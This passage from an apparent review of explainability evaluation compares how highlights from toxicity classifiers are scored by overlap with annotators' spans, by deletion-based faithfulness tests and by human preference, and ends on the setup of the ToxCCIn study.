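Xiang and colleagues object to overlap because annotators did not mark the spans as the "interpretation" of a post's toxicity. This objection seems to be about what people would accept as an explanation, although it sounds like the argument that spans are not the classifier's reasons. They expect an interpretable model to pick out words people would consider a reasonable justification, and they defend this standard by saying that the explanations are for human consumption.

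By that standard, an explanation doesn't have to give the classifier's reasons. People can judge whether some words would justify a decision without knowing whether those words produced it.

There are therefore two complaints that someone might make about overlap:

- **It misses faithfulness.** Overlap compares a highlight with people's marks and never consults the classifier. A preference study doesn't solve this problem, because the participants see a post and some highlights, and have no view of the classifier's workings either.
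- **It is an indirect measure of acceptance.** An annotator who marked "idiot" as responsible for a post's toxicity has not been asked whether "idiot" and "clown" together would be a good explanation, and might well prefer it. A preference study does solve this problem, because it puts the question to people directly.

Xiang and colleagues' criticism fits the complaint about acceptance better. They object to the instructions that the annotators followed, and they propose asking people a different question. They also mention "other known issues in automated evaluation", citing two papers on grading computer-generated text, a field where researchers worry that automatic scores fail to match human judgement.

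Their position is consistent, but they give up the premise that an explanation should be graded on whether it gives the classifier's reasons. Citing their preference study as a solution to unfaithful highlights would be a mistake. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review of how researchers evaluate explanations, notes that several papers warn against conflating how convincing an explanation is with how correct it is.

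### When overlap misleads

For a highlight that is meant to give the classifier's reasons, whether overlap misleads depends on what the classifier relied on:

| | Highlight is on the marked span | Highlight is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier relied on the span** | High overlap, and the highlight is right | Low overlap, and the highlight is wrong |
| **Classifier relied on something else** | High overlap, but the highlight is wrong | Low overlap, though the highlight may be right |

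Overlap scores an explanation correctly whenever the classifier relied on the marked span. When the classifier relied on something else, an explanation that wrongly highlights the marked span can get a perfect score, while one that highlights what the classifier actually used gets zero. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) describes both failures and attributes them to people's prior knowledge being independent of the model. One of its examples of a plausible explanation that reveals nothing about the classifier is the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image. The outline of a dog looks like a sensible explanation for the label "dog", although the program drew it without using the classifier.

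The same study notes that the flaw is hard to see when a model's own reasoning is plausible. Overlap works in those cases, which may help explain why it has remained popular. But researchers can only tell which row of the table a post belongs in if they already know what the classifier relied on, which is what they wanted to learn from the highlight.

*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a low score for an explanation that may be right. It dealt with classifiers that take both images and text, and the explanations were written as sentences. One classifier answered yes when asked whether a picture showed a storm. An explainer trained only on human explanations cited the sky above the clouds. Another, also trained to imitate the classifier's internal workings, wrote "yes because it is black and white". The second explanation is less like what a person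 would write, but it could reveal that the classifier mistakes black-and-white pictures for stormy ones.

The researchers say only that the classifier "may" be using this shortcut, and the example alone doesn't show that it does. They also asked two annotators to rate how well explanations justified the classifier's predictions, without consulting the human explanations. On this dataset, the explainer that imitated the classifier averaged 2.53 out of 5, compared with 1.90 for the other. So people can value an explanation that differs from the one they would have given.

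A low overlap score is hard to interpret for the same reason. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) lists three possible causes: a poor explanation method, an inaccurate model, or a model that reasons differently from people. Errors in the gold spans are a fourth possible cause, and Schouten and colleagues suspected them in many of the cases they read.

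Inaccurate predictions are the easiest of these to find, because researchers can check them against the labels. We should expect a highlight that explains a mistake to look strange. Telling a poor method from a classifier with unusual reasons is much harder. In the SemEval competition, one team extracted highlights from LSTM classifiers in two ways. Attention got an overlap score of 50.07, while masking words and measuring how the output changed got 38.29. Masking may have scored lower because it was the worse method, or because it correctly showed that the classifier depended on words that annotators had left unmarked.

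### What agreement can still show

Many attribution methods, including those based on gradients or on deleting words, do not use human annotations. Ju and colleagues concede that if such a method highlights the same words as people do, the agreement can be seen as coming from the model's reasoning, because it would otherwise be something of a coincidence.

An invented example shows how far this goes. Suppose that each of 100 posts has one marked word and that every highlight is a single word, so that overlap is either 1 or 0. The classifier relied on the marked word in 60 posts and on another word in 40. Three methods try to explain it:

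| Method | Posts explained correctly | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Always finds the word the classifier relied on | 100 | 0.60 |
| Finds that word in three quarters of posts of each kind | 75 | 0.46 |
| Ignores the classifier and predicts what annotators marked | 60 | 1.00 |

The 0.46 assumes that one in ten of the second method's errors on the other 40 posts falls on the marked word by chance. Overlap correctly ranks the perfect method above the error-prone one, because both get their information from the classifier. But it ranks the method that does not use the classifier above both, although that method explains the fewest posts correctly.

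Even the ranking of the perfect and careless methods depends on how the classifier works. If the classifier relied on the marked word in only 5 of the 100 posts, the perfect method would score 0.05 and the careless one 0.06, because the careless method would sometimes pick a marked word by mistake.

Ju and colleagues add that disagreement with people cannot refute a set of attribution scores. This is true for any single post. But if high agreement over many posts makes it more likely that a method describes the classifier correctly, then low agreement must make it less likely, even if only slightly.

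An attribution method that tends to pick striking words can also agree with annotators whatever the classifier is doing, because insults are emotionally charged and stand out from the words around them. A plain word list scored 64.98 in the competition, although it explains nothing about a classifier. One way to check for this is to run the method on a classifier with scrambled weights and see whether the agreement disappears.

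Another legitimate use of overlap is to check whether a model is right for the right reasons. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of graph neural networks, uses human rationales to look for the Clever Hans effect, in which a model gets correct answers from accidental patterns in its training data. The effect is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioner.

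This use requires researchers to show first, by some other test, that the highlights are faithful. They can then compare the highlights with people's marks and treat low overlap as a warning about the classifier. For example, if a faithful highlight shows that a classifier flagged a post because of the word "gay", its disagreement with the gold span is useful information about the classifier. The comparison then evaluates the classifier, not the explanation. *BAGEL* objects to calling such a score the "accuracy" of an explanation, since similarity to a human rationale does not guarantee that the explanation contains the model's own reasoning.

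*A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (Mohseni and Ragan, 2018) gives the fullest defence of human marks as a benchmark. It compares two ways of involving people. In the first, people give feedback on existing explanations, for example by choosing the best one. The result applies only to the explanations they saw, and seeing a machine's explanation may bias their judgement. In the second, people mark the important parts of the input before seeing any explanation. Researchers can reuse those marks to grade methods developed later, which is an advantage over preference studies, since those need new participants for every new pair of classifiers.

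For Mohseni and Ragan's benchmark, ten people outlined the most important region in each of 100 images. In articles about electronics and medicine, two electrical engineers and two physicians marked the words a reader would need to recognise the topic. Mohseni and Ragan used the outlines to grade LIME's explanations of a Google image classifier and found a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.58.

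They took the low precision to mean that LIME had highlighted irrelevant regions, such as two patches beside a cat. Although the patches were irrelevant to the people who drew the outlines, the classifier may have used them, for instance if cats in its training images tended to appear against similar backgrounds. The benchmark's advantages in cost and bias therefore don't answer the complaint that overlap fails to measure faithfulness, a problem that arose in its first application.

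A more modest defence treats agreement with people as a separate criterion, one of several. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review that organises measures of explanation quality, lists it under plausibility, on the grounds that explanations that match people's expectations are easier to accept and interpret. This is reasonable as long as nobody uses the plausibility score to support a claim about how the model works.

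### After training on the marks

Ju and colleagues' concession applies only to methods developed without human annotations. Many newer classifiers are trained on these annotations, which makes high overlap much less informative. They could resemble the method in the invented example that scored 1.00 by predicting the marks. Whether they do depends on how the training connects the marks to the classifier's decision.

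*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* describes one of the most direct approaches. BERT has 144 separate sets of attention scores, known as heads. The researchers chose one head and added a penalty to the training objective for any difference between its attention and the annotators' marks. In simplified form, training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i - r_i)^2$$

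where $L_{\text{label}}$ measures errors in the predicted label, $a_i$ is the share of the head's attention on token $i$, and $r_i$ is 1 if annotators marked that token and 0 if they didn't. The number $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty, and the researchers used 10.

This formula does not make the predicted label depend on the chosen head. That head could learn to reproduce the annotators' marks while the other 143 heads largely determined the label. The researchers got similar results with any head they chose and with every layer from the sixth to the eleventh, which they took as a sign of robustness. But the results would also be similar if almost any head could learn to reproduce the marks, whatever its part in the decision.

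On HateXplain, the trained head had an IoU-F1 of 0.539, compared with 0.130 for the attention of an ordinary BERT classifier. Comprehensiveness, which is the fall in confidence after deleting the highlighted words, went slightly the other way, from 0.447 to 0.417. Sufficiency improved, meaning that the classifier kept its confidence better when it saw only the highlighted words. Overlap had thus quadrupled with no clear gain in faithfulness. On Portuguese comments, the researchers compared their method with LIME and SHAP explanations of classifiers built on the same Portuguese version of BERT:

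| Source of the highlights | IoU-F1 | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.586 | 0.909 |
| SHAP | 0.660 | 0.846 |
| Attention trained on human marks | 0.716 | 0.454 |

The trained attention had the best overlap but by far the lowest comprehensiveness. This may be partly because it highlighted fewer words, as its higher precision at about the same recall suggests, and deleting fewer words tends to lower the classifier's confidence less. Still, these figures give little support to the paper's claim that its explanations are "more faithful". Muscato and colleagues, who rebuilt the method, also found it strong on overlap in both languages. But on versions of the deletion tests that disturb each word in proportion to its attention score, it did worse than a model trained first to predict the marks and then to classify.

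The paper's examples show how hard it is to tell from trained attention why a model made its decision. One post reads "Go back to where you came from — but I don't hate all immigrants". Ordinary BERT gave most attention to "you", "go" and "back", while the trained version concentrated on "all" (0.445) and "hate" (0.394). The paper presents this as an improvement because annotators had marked those words as decisive. But many readers would find the hostility in the first half of the sentence, and "hate" appears only in a denial. Another post uses a reclaimed slur in a friendly way. The trained version put more than 99% of its attention on the slur and correctly classified the post as inoffensive, so heavy attention to a word doesn't show that the word counted towards toxicity.

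Some evidence suggests that the training also affects decisions. Annotators had labelled a post comparing refugees to rabid foxes as hate speech. With the training, the classifier's probability for that label rose from 7% to 39%, but it still chose "offensive", at 60%.

Xiang and colleagues also trained their classifier on marked spans, giving equal weight to labelling posts and to finding toxic tokens. A high overlap score for this classifier therefore partly measures how well it learned to predict annotators' marks. Its token scores, however, also determine its output, because the highest one becomes the score of the post. If training raises the score of "idiot", it also changes how the classifier scores posts that contain the word. As the "brown" sentence showed, though, other words can influence a token's score.

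In *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024) train a classifier to score the words that annotators marked in a post, taken alone, higher for the correct class than random selections of words from the same post. They produce a range of classifiers that balance this goal differently against ordinary accuracy. They do not train the highlights, which come from applying unmodified LIME or SHAP to the trained classifier.

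With DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, the AUPRC of LIME's highlights on HateXplain rose by only 1.1 percentage points, and accuracy fell by 0.8. An older type of classifier based on word frequencies gained 7.0 points of AUPRC but lost 9.4 points of accuracy. This classifier may have owed part of its accuracy to words that people don't mark, which would be evidence that classifiers and people can use different features to detect hate speech. But the researchers gave ordinary accuracy only 0.2% of the weight when training that version, which could by itself explain much of the loss.

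For DistilBERT, sufficiency improved by 0.25, while comprehensiveness fell by 0.03. Resck and colleagues consider this a good result for faithfulness overall. But the improvement in sufficiency is less impressive than it looks, because the classifier is tested on only the highlighted words, and the researchers had trained it on texts of that kind.

Resck and colleagues also answer an ethical objection, which they attribute to Jacovi and Goldberg, that pursuing plausibility means trying to convince users with reasons that may be false. They reply that they change the classifier's decisions and never adjust the explanation method to please anyone. If the classifier comes to rely on the words people mark, a highlight on those words is both plausible and true. This is a good reply if the explanation method is faithful. They acknowledge in a footnote that their approach assumes a perfectly faithful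 method and that no such method is evident, although they consider LIME and SHAP good enough in practice.

They did not ask people to judge the resulting highlights because they considered this equivalent to the marking that annotators had already done. Xiang and colleagues deny that equivalence when they object that annotators did not mark spans as interpretations. An annotator decides which words to mark, often stopping at the most obvious insult, while a judge decides whether someone else's selection is good enough. Researchers can find out whether the two tasks favour the same highlights only by having people do both.

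## Automatic tests on the model itself, and where they fail

Researchers can test a highlight without annotated spans or human judges by deleting the highlighted words, or keeping only them, and measuring how much the classifier's output changes. Unlike overlap, these tests can detect a highlight that people would accept but that did not affect the prediction.

### Deleting the highlighted words, or keeping only them

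Most later work uses two formulas from ERASER, the benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that a classifier gives to its own predicted label for a text $x$, and let $r$ be the highlighted words. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without the highlighted words. High comprehensiveness is good, but so is low sufficiency, because it means that the classifier loses little confidence when it sees only the highlighted words. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, reverse the sign so that a high number is good for both:

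$$\text{sufficiency} = 1 - \max(0,\; m(x) - m(r))$$

Take "Only an idiot would trust that clown of a mayor" again, with "idiot" as the gold span. Suppose a classifier gives it a toxicity of 0.90, mainly because the training data was full of abusive comments about mayors. With invented probabilities for the shortened versions, four possible highlights score as follows:

| Highlight | Token F1 | Toxicity without these words | Toxicity of these words alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency, ERASER (low is good) | Sufficiency, Carton (high is good) |
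|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "idiot" | 1 | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| "idiot", "clown" | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| "mayor" | 0 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| "idiot", "clown", "mayor" | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The highlight on "mayor" has no overlap with the gold span but does well on both tests, while the highlight on "idiot" has perfect overlap but does badly on them. The tests are more useful to a developer here, since this classifier would probably flag harmless comments about mayors too.

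The three-word highlight beats "mayor" on both tests, although two of its words matter little. Longer highlights have a built-in advantage, and a highlight on the whole comment would get a perfect sufficiency score. DeYoung and colleagues therefore fix the length. They either highlight the average number of words that people marked in that dataset, or average the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. They also score random highlights as a baseline, which had a comprehensiveness of 0.058 on film reviews, compared with 0.129 for attention and 0.187 for LIME. Attention nevertheless agreed better than LIME with people's marks. DeYoung and colleagues called the measurement of faithfulness an open question and did not claim that their tests were the best.

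### How people's own marks score

If classifiers relied on the words that people mark, human rationales should do well on these tests. Carton and colleagues checked this by treating human rationales as if a program had produced them. They used six datasets: personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, two collections of film reviews, and three tasks that pair a text with a question or claim. On each, they trained logistic regression, a random forest (which combines many decision trees), an LSTM and RoBERTa (a close relative of BERT).

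The human rationales often scored poorly. With RoBERTa, the most accurate model, their comprehensiveness was only 0.3 to 0.5, and it was far lower with the older kinds of model. Their sufficiency was lower for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or the random forest in five of the six datasets. The same rationales can therefore score worse just because the classifier is better. One possible reason is that RoBERTa uses context, which a few isolated words lack, while logistic regression ignores it.

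Marked words can score poorly even if the classifier used them. One Wikipedia comment contained two insults, but the annotator marked only one. The marked insult had a perfect sufficiency score of 1.0, because it alone was enough for the model to call the comment an attack. Its comprehensiveness was 0.001, because deleting it left the other insult in place. Carton and colleagues blame the annotator, who was supposed to mark every attack. But a program that correctly highlighted one of the two insults would get the same near-zero comprehensiveness score, even if the classifier had used both.

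Averaging over highlights of different lengths helps, since the fall in confidence appears once the highlight includes both insults. Such redundancy seems to be common in abusive comments. When Carton and colleagues dropped random words from the human rationales in the Wikipedia data, sufficiency fell slowly but comprehensiveness fell fast. They take this to mean that several of the marked words would each have been enough on its own.

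### Scores from two different classifiers

Another Wikipedia comment said only that something made sense and wished the reader well. It contained no attack, so its human rationale was empty. The empty rationale had a sufficiency of 0.971, because the model predicted "no attack" even when it received no text.

Carton and colleagues correct for this by measuring how far the model's confidence falls when it sees an empty input, $\varnothing$. Call that fall $d = \max(0, m(x) - m(\varnothing))$. It is roughly the most that any highlight can explain. Their corrected scores amount to

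$$\text{comprehensiveness}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\max(0,\, m(x) - m(x \setminus r))}{d}, \qquad \text{sufficiency}_{\text{norm}} = 1 - \frac{\max(0,\, m(x) - m(r))}{d}$$

with any result outside the range from 0 to 1 cut off at the nearer end. On the Wikipedia data, the correction removed most of the apparent sufficiency of the rationales for harmless comments.

The correction can also reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Suppose the classifier that treats "mayor" as toxic gives the comment a toxicity of 0.90 and an empty input 0.10. Then $d$ is 0.80, and the highlight on "mayor" has a corrected comprehensiveness of 0.65/0.80, or 0.81. Suppose a second classifier also gives the comment 0.90 but gives an empty input 0.60, so $d$ is 0.30. If deleting its highlighted word lowers its confidence by 0.28, its raw score is less than half the first classifier's, but its corrected score is higher,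 at 0.28/0.30, or 0.93.

This correction is not enough if classifiers spread their reliance over different numbers of words. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this with two linear models. Each has four inputs and outputs 1 when all are present and 0 when none are. The first has weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Ranking the inputs by weight explains both models perfectly. But if we delete the inputs in that order and average the total fall in output after each deletion, the first model scores 0.75 and the second 0.90. The second scores higher only because it relies on fewer inputs.

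Edin and colleagues found large differences between real models too. On short restaurant and business reviews, the best score any ranking of the words could reach was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first but poor for the second. They correct for this by searching for the best and worst possible rankings for each text and rescaling the score to lie between them. Trying every ranking is feasible only for very short texts, so they use an approximate search for longer ones.

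Rescaling often changed which model appeared to have the more faithful explanations, but it seldom changed which attribution method did best on a given model. On a set of news articles, the correlation between raw and rescaled rankings by comprehensiveness was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods.

Edin and colleagues list eleven studies that compare raw scores across models. In one of them, Resck and colleagues trained classifiers to rely on the words that annotators had marked, and sufficiency improved while comprehensiveness fell slightly. These changes are hard to interpret because training may have changed the range of possible scores. The small fall in comprehensiveness after researchers trained BERT's attention on human marks is hard to interpret for the same reason. Xiang and colleagues would have had this problem too if they had used these scores instead of their preference study,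 because they compared a BERT classifier with a logistic regression.

### Each way of removing a word favours a different method

Using one classifier avoids that problem, but researchers still have to choose how to remove a word. Ju and colleagues argue that this choice can determine the result, and they list this as the second of three mistakes, or logic traps.

Ju and colleagues start their argument with a test that deletes a single word and records the fall in the model's confidence. Leave-one-out, one of the simplest attribution methods, calculates its scores in exactly this way, so a method that produces similar scores will do well on the test. They conclude that such tests measure the similarity between two attribution methods rather than faithfulness.

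To demonstrate this, they applied three methods to a BERT model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Besides leave-one-out, they used Marg, which replaces a word with others that BERT considers likely in the same place, and HEDGE, which scores a stretch of text by replacing all the other words with a meaningless padding token. They then graded the methods with three tests, in each of which a higher score is better:

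| Attribution method | Delete important words | Replace important words | Pad unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method scores best on the test that most resembles it, and a second way of calculating the scores produced the same three winners. However, the evidence is weaker than it appears from the table. Marg leads the replacement test by only 0.013, and HEDGE comes last in the first two tests and wins only the one that the researchers designed in its favour. That test also changes unimportant words instead of important ones, which makes it closer to a test of sufficiency.

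Ju and colleagues' claim that nobody should use these tests to compare attribution methods seems too strong. If removing "mayor" lowers a classifier's confidence from 0.90 to 0.25, that drop is a fact about the classifier, whichever method was used to find the word. The mistake is to treat one kind of removal as definitive. We would have more reason to call a method faithful if it scored best under several kinds of removal, but none of the three did.

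Their argument casts doubt on some of the toxicity results. On the Portuguese comments, LIME and SHAP scored far better than trained attention on comprehensiveness, but both methods work by hiding words, so a deletion test like comprehensiveness may favour them.

Recent work is more cautious about such scores. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter et al., 2026) uses similar tests on medical images but treats them only as complementary evidence, because the results can change with the replacement values or the order of removal. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that researchers measure faithfulness in several non-equivalent ways. One is to check whether the attribution scores add up to the change in the model's output, but any method designed to have that property passes automatically.

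### Inputs unlike anything in the training data

Deleting "idiot", "clown" and "mayor" from the comment leaves "Only an would trust that of a". A classifier trained on real comments has not learned to score text like this. Its confidence may fall because the important words are gone or because the remaining text is strange.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) describes an extreme case in which someone trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words, then tests an explanation by replacing the word with BERT's mask token. The result always depends on the model's output for the mask token alone, which never appeared in the training data. That output comes largely from accidents such as the model's random initial weights. People expect an explanation to reflect what a model has learned, so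 Hase and colleagues consider such scores misleading.

They compared five ways of removing words: deleting them, replacing them with the mask token, replacing their numerical representations with zeros, blocking the model's attention to them, and averaging over plausible substitutes. They removed the same random words in each condition and measured how much accuracy the models lost. Some loss is inevitable when information is removed, but differences between the conditions must come from the removal method. Accuracy fell least with masking and blocked attention. On film reviews, BERT lost up to 10.45 percentage points more accuracy with zeros than with the mask token, and RoBERTa lost up to 4.72 points more with deletion, the method Carton and colleagues had used, than with blocked attention.

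Hase and colleagues' main fix is to train the model on incomplete text as well. For every training text, they add a copy with the same label but most of its words randomly removed. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average but raised it by up to 22.9 points on incomplete texts. It also lowered many explanation scores. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the comprehensiveness of the best highlights from a random search fell from 55.8 to 31.6 out of 100. Much of the original score may therefore have come from the model's reaction to incomplete text, although the retrained model may also have learned to depend less on any particular words.

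*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) similarly builds masking into training and adds a check that the masked test inputs resemble the training data. Because retraining produces a new classifier, this approach suits a researcher who is still developing a model, but it can't show whether the highlights from a classifier already in use are faithful.

*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) leaves the classifier unchanged and uses a second model to rewrite the important words. With an instruction-tuned version of Gemma, an open language model from Google, erasing or masking words often produced inputs unlike normal text, while the rewritten versions still resembled it. But a rewrite adds content as well as removing it. If an editor changes "idiot" to "genius", the toxicity score may fall because an insult is gone or because a compliment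 has appeared. Neutral fillers can also distort the result. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024) notes that replacing words with padding favours methods that pick the words least similar to the padding token.

Another repair, called soft tests, removes words at random. Each word's attribution score, between 0 and 1, is the probability of keeping it when measuring sufficiency, or of removing it when measuring comprehensiveness. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) identifies a flaw in these tests. If one method's scores average 0.7 on the ten-word comment about the mayor and another's average 0.3, the sufficiency test keeps an average of seven words for the first method and three for the second. The first method may score better only because the model sees more of the comment.

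Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to a single power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text, and repeat the test for different shares. On two language models, no method was consistently best at sufficiency. Their new attribution method did well at comprehensiveness, but this result calls for some caution because Ju and colleagues warn about tests that resemble the methods they evaluate.

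### Raising the score without a better explanation

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) deliberately exploited the strangeness of the shortened texts. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. The researchers trained a detector to distinguish complete texts from highlights alone and from the text left after deleting a highlight, then placed it in front of an ordinary classifier. Complete texts went to the classifier. The system reported zero confidence in the original label when the detector recognised leftover text, and full confidence when it recognised a highlight alone.

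Adding the detector raised the comprehensiveness of attention highlights on film reviews from 0.18 to 0.89, without changing the highlights or the classifier's accuracy on complete reviews. Even random highlights scored 0.65 with the detector, compared with 0.38 for LIME on the unmodified classifier.

No platform would build such a system to help its moderators, but researchers could produce a milder version of this effect by accident. Any training that changes how a classifier treats fragments can also change these scores. Resck and colleagues trained on marked words alone, which may have had this effect.

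Hsia and colleagues also gamed EVAL-X, a test in which a separate model, trained on randomly masked texts, predicts the label from the highlight. EVAL-X was meant to detect highlighters that merely encode their predicted label, for instance by marking a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one. The researchers found two simple encoding schemes that still earned the best possible scores.

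Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, had reached a more optimistic conclusion. They asked why anyone should use LIME if comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure quality and a program can search directly for the ranking of words that scores best on them. On a RoBERTa model for film reviews, their search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740, compared with 0.682 for LIME, and also had better sufficiency. They worried that the search might exploit quirks of the model and return nonsense, but found no strong evidence of this. Its highlights did well on several other tests and were competitive where the researchers knew the right answer.

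These results are compatible because Zhou and Shah changed only the highlights, while Hsia and colleagues changed only the classifier's response to incomplete text. The scores are thus more useful for choosing between attribution methods on one unmodified classifier than for showing that a new training method makes classifiers more faithful. Even on one classifier, a high score is a modest achievement, since Hase and colleagues found that LIME had worse sufficiency than the best of a limited number of random highlights in nine of ten comparisons.

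### Lessons from computer-generated text

When Xiang and colleagues criticise automated evaluation, they cite two papers on computer-generated text, by Novikova and colleagues (2017) and Manning and colleagues (2020). Researchers often grade such text, for example a description generated from data, by how many words it shares with a human-written reference. In their position paper *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification*, Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022) report that these scores correlate poorly with human ratings.

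One reason is that there are many ways to say the same thing. "The mayor is a fool" and "the city's leader is an idiot" mean nearly the same but share few words, while "the mayor is no fool" shares most of its words with the first sentence and means the opposite. With highlights, the program and the annotator choose from the same words in the same post, so the program can't lose points for a paraphrase.

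The analogy between gold spans and reference texts holds better for another weakness, which is that both penalise acceptable answers that differ from them. Research on generated text therefore gives good reason to check overlap scores against human judgement, but it can't show how much the two disagree for highlights. A score that is unreliable for single posts could also still rank two classifiers correctly over thousands of posts, provided its errors did not favour either classifier.

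The analogy mostly doesn't apply to comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which involve no reference text. Those scores can fail because of how a test removes words or how a classifier handles the rest, and neither problem arises when counting shared words.

### Explanations written in sentences

A language model can explain a verdict in its own words, such as "This comment is toxic because it insults the mayor and anyone who trusts him." Overlap with marked spans does not apply directly, since "insults" and "anyone" aren't in the comment, and there is no obvious set of words to delete. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), which deals with image classifiers, describes accepted faithfulness tests for written explanations as underdeveloped. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), covers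 highlights, free text and step-by-step reasoning, and argues that no single measure is enough for all tasks and uses.

*Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* tests whether a model's later answers are consistent with the reasons it gave. First, the model classifies a post as toxic or harmless and lists its reasons. The researchers then show it the post and those reasons and ask whether it needs more information, either from the post or from outside knowledge. Finally, they test the reasons one at a time. If the model called the post toxic, they show it a single reason and ask whether that reason is enough. If it called the post harmless, they leave out one reason and ask whether the remaining reasons are enough.

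Six scores summarise the answers. Two measure how confident, relevant and varied the original reasons are, two measure how much the model adds when asked again, and the last two measure whether it treats each reason as sufficient for a toxic verdict or necessary for a harmless one. The researchers calculate confidence from the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words, giving more weight to the words that matter most to the meaning. They tested four models on five datasets, including HateXplain and Civil Comments, the source of the SemEval competition's posts. Three of the scores on Civil Comments were:

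| Model | Strength of the reasons | Each reason sufficient | Each reason necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.591 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.559 | 0.339 | 0.107 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.701 | 0.085 | 0.047 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.544 | 0.035 | 0.326 |

The models generally gave strong reasons but treated them inconsistently. The largest model affirmed its full list of reasons for more than 90% of posts but rarely rated a single reason as enough. Llama 3.1 8B indicated that no further reasons were needed for roughly half the posts, yet generated more at least 80% of the time. Ministral's high necessity score is misleading because its output tended to call for more reasons whatever its verdict. All four models date from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

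The test assumes, debatably, that any one reason for calling a post toxic should be enough by itself. That fits a comment with two insults, but not one where a sarcastic tone and a reference to someone's religion are hostile only in combination. A model that doesn't classify such a post as toxic on only one of those grounds may be reasoning well. The strength score also depends mostly on the model's own confidence, so the paper's description of the explanations as "highly plausible" doesn't come from asking people. The researchers acknowledge that they had no correct answers to check their scores against, and that the method requires word probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide.

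Explanations can also be consistent without being faithful. A model that flagged every comment about mayors could give the insult as the reason each time, repeat that reason at every stage and get an excellent consistency score, even though the mention of a mayor triggered the flag.

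## The ToxCCIn study: the same two classifiers judged by overlap and by people

In a workshop paper published in April 2021, Xiang and colleagues evaluated the same two classifiers by toxic span overlap and by human preference. One was their own BERT-MT (for "multi-task"), which gives every token a toxicity score. The other was a logistic regression on single words and word pairs, a kind of model that researchers widely regard as interpretable. BERT-MT's overlap score was more than six times as high as the logistic regression's, and people preferred its explanations a little over twice as often. Both margins are hard to interpret, especially the overlap margin.

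### How BERT-MT scores a post

By its last layer, BERT has turned each token into a vector $h_i$ that draws on the whole post. BERT-MT multiplies every vector by the same learned weights $w$, which gives one toxicity score per token. The highest of these is the score of the post:

$$s_i = h_i \cdot w, \qquad \tilde{s} = \max_i s_i$$

Training reduces errors on whole posts and on single tokens together:

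$$L = \lambda \sum_{\text{posts}} (\tilde{s} - y)^2 \;+\; (1-\lambda) \sum_{\text{posts with spans}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (s_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a toxic post and 0 for any other, and $y_i$ is 1 for a token inside a gold span. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.5. Only some of their posts had span labels, so they alternated between posts with and without them.

Suppose the post is "Only an idiot would trust that clown of a mayor", the gold span is "idiot", and partway through training BERT-MT gives "idiot" 0.97, "clown" 0.62 and every other token a score near zero. The post's score is the highest token score, 0.97, which is almost right, so the post label causes hardly any change. Under the span label, the 0.62 for "clown" counts as an error, and training lowers it. BERT-MT can therefore learn annotators' habit of stopping at the first insult, and a toxic post label doesn't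 correct this because it requires only one high-scoring token. A non-toxic label is stricter because it requires every token to score near zero.

Under this design, a post can cross the threshold only if one of its tokens does, but that token's own meaning may not be what raised the score, as the "brown" sentence showed. In principle, the network could give a comma a high score because the whole sentence is sarcastic. Span training discourages that, but does so by teaching the network which tokens people mark.

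### Accuracy on difficult posts

The researchers built a set of 30,000 posts from Civil Comments, half of them toxic, and used 14,000 for training. To make the set difficult, they included 8,000 non-toxic posts that contained a word common in gold spans, such as "stupid", but that only 10% to 30% of raters had found toxic. The classifiers had to learn that such words don't always make a post toxic.

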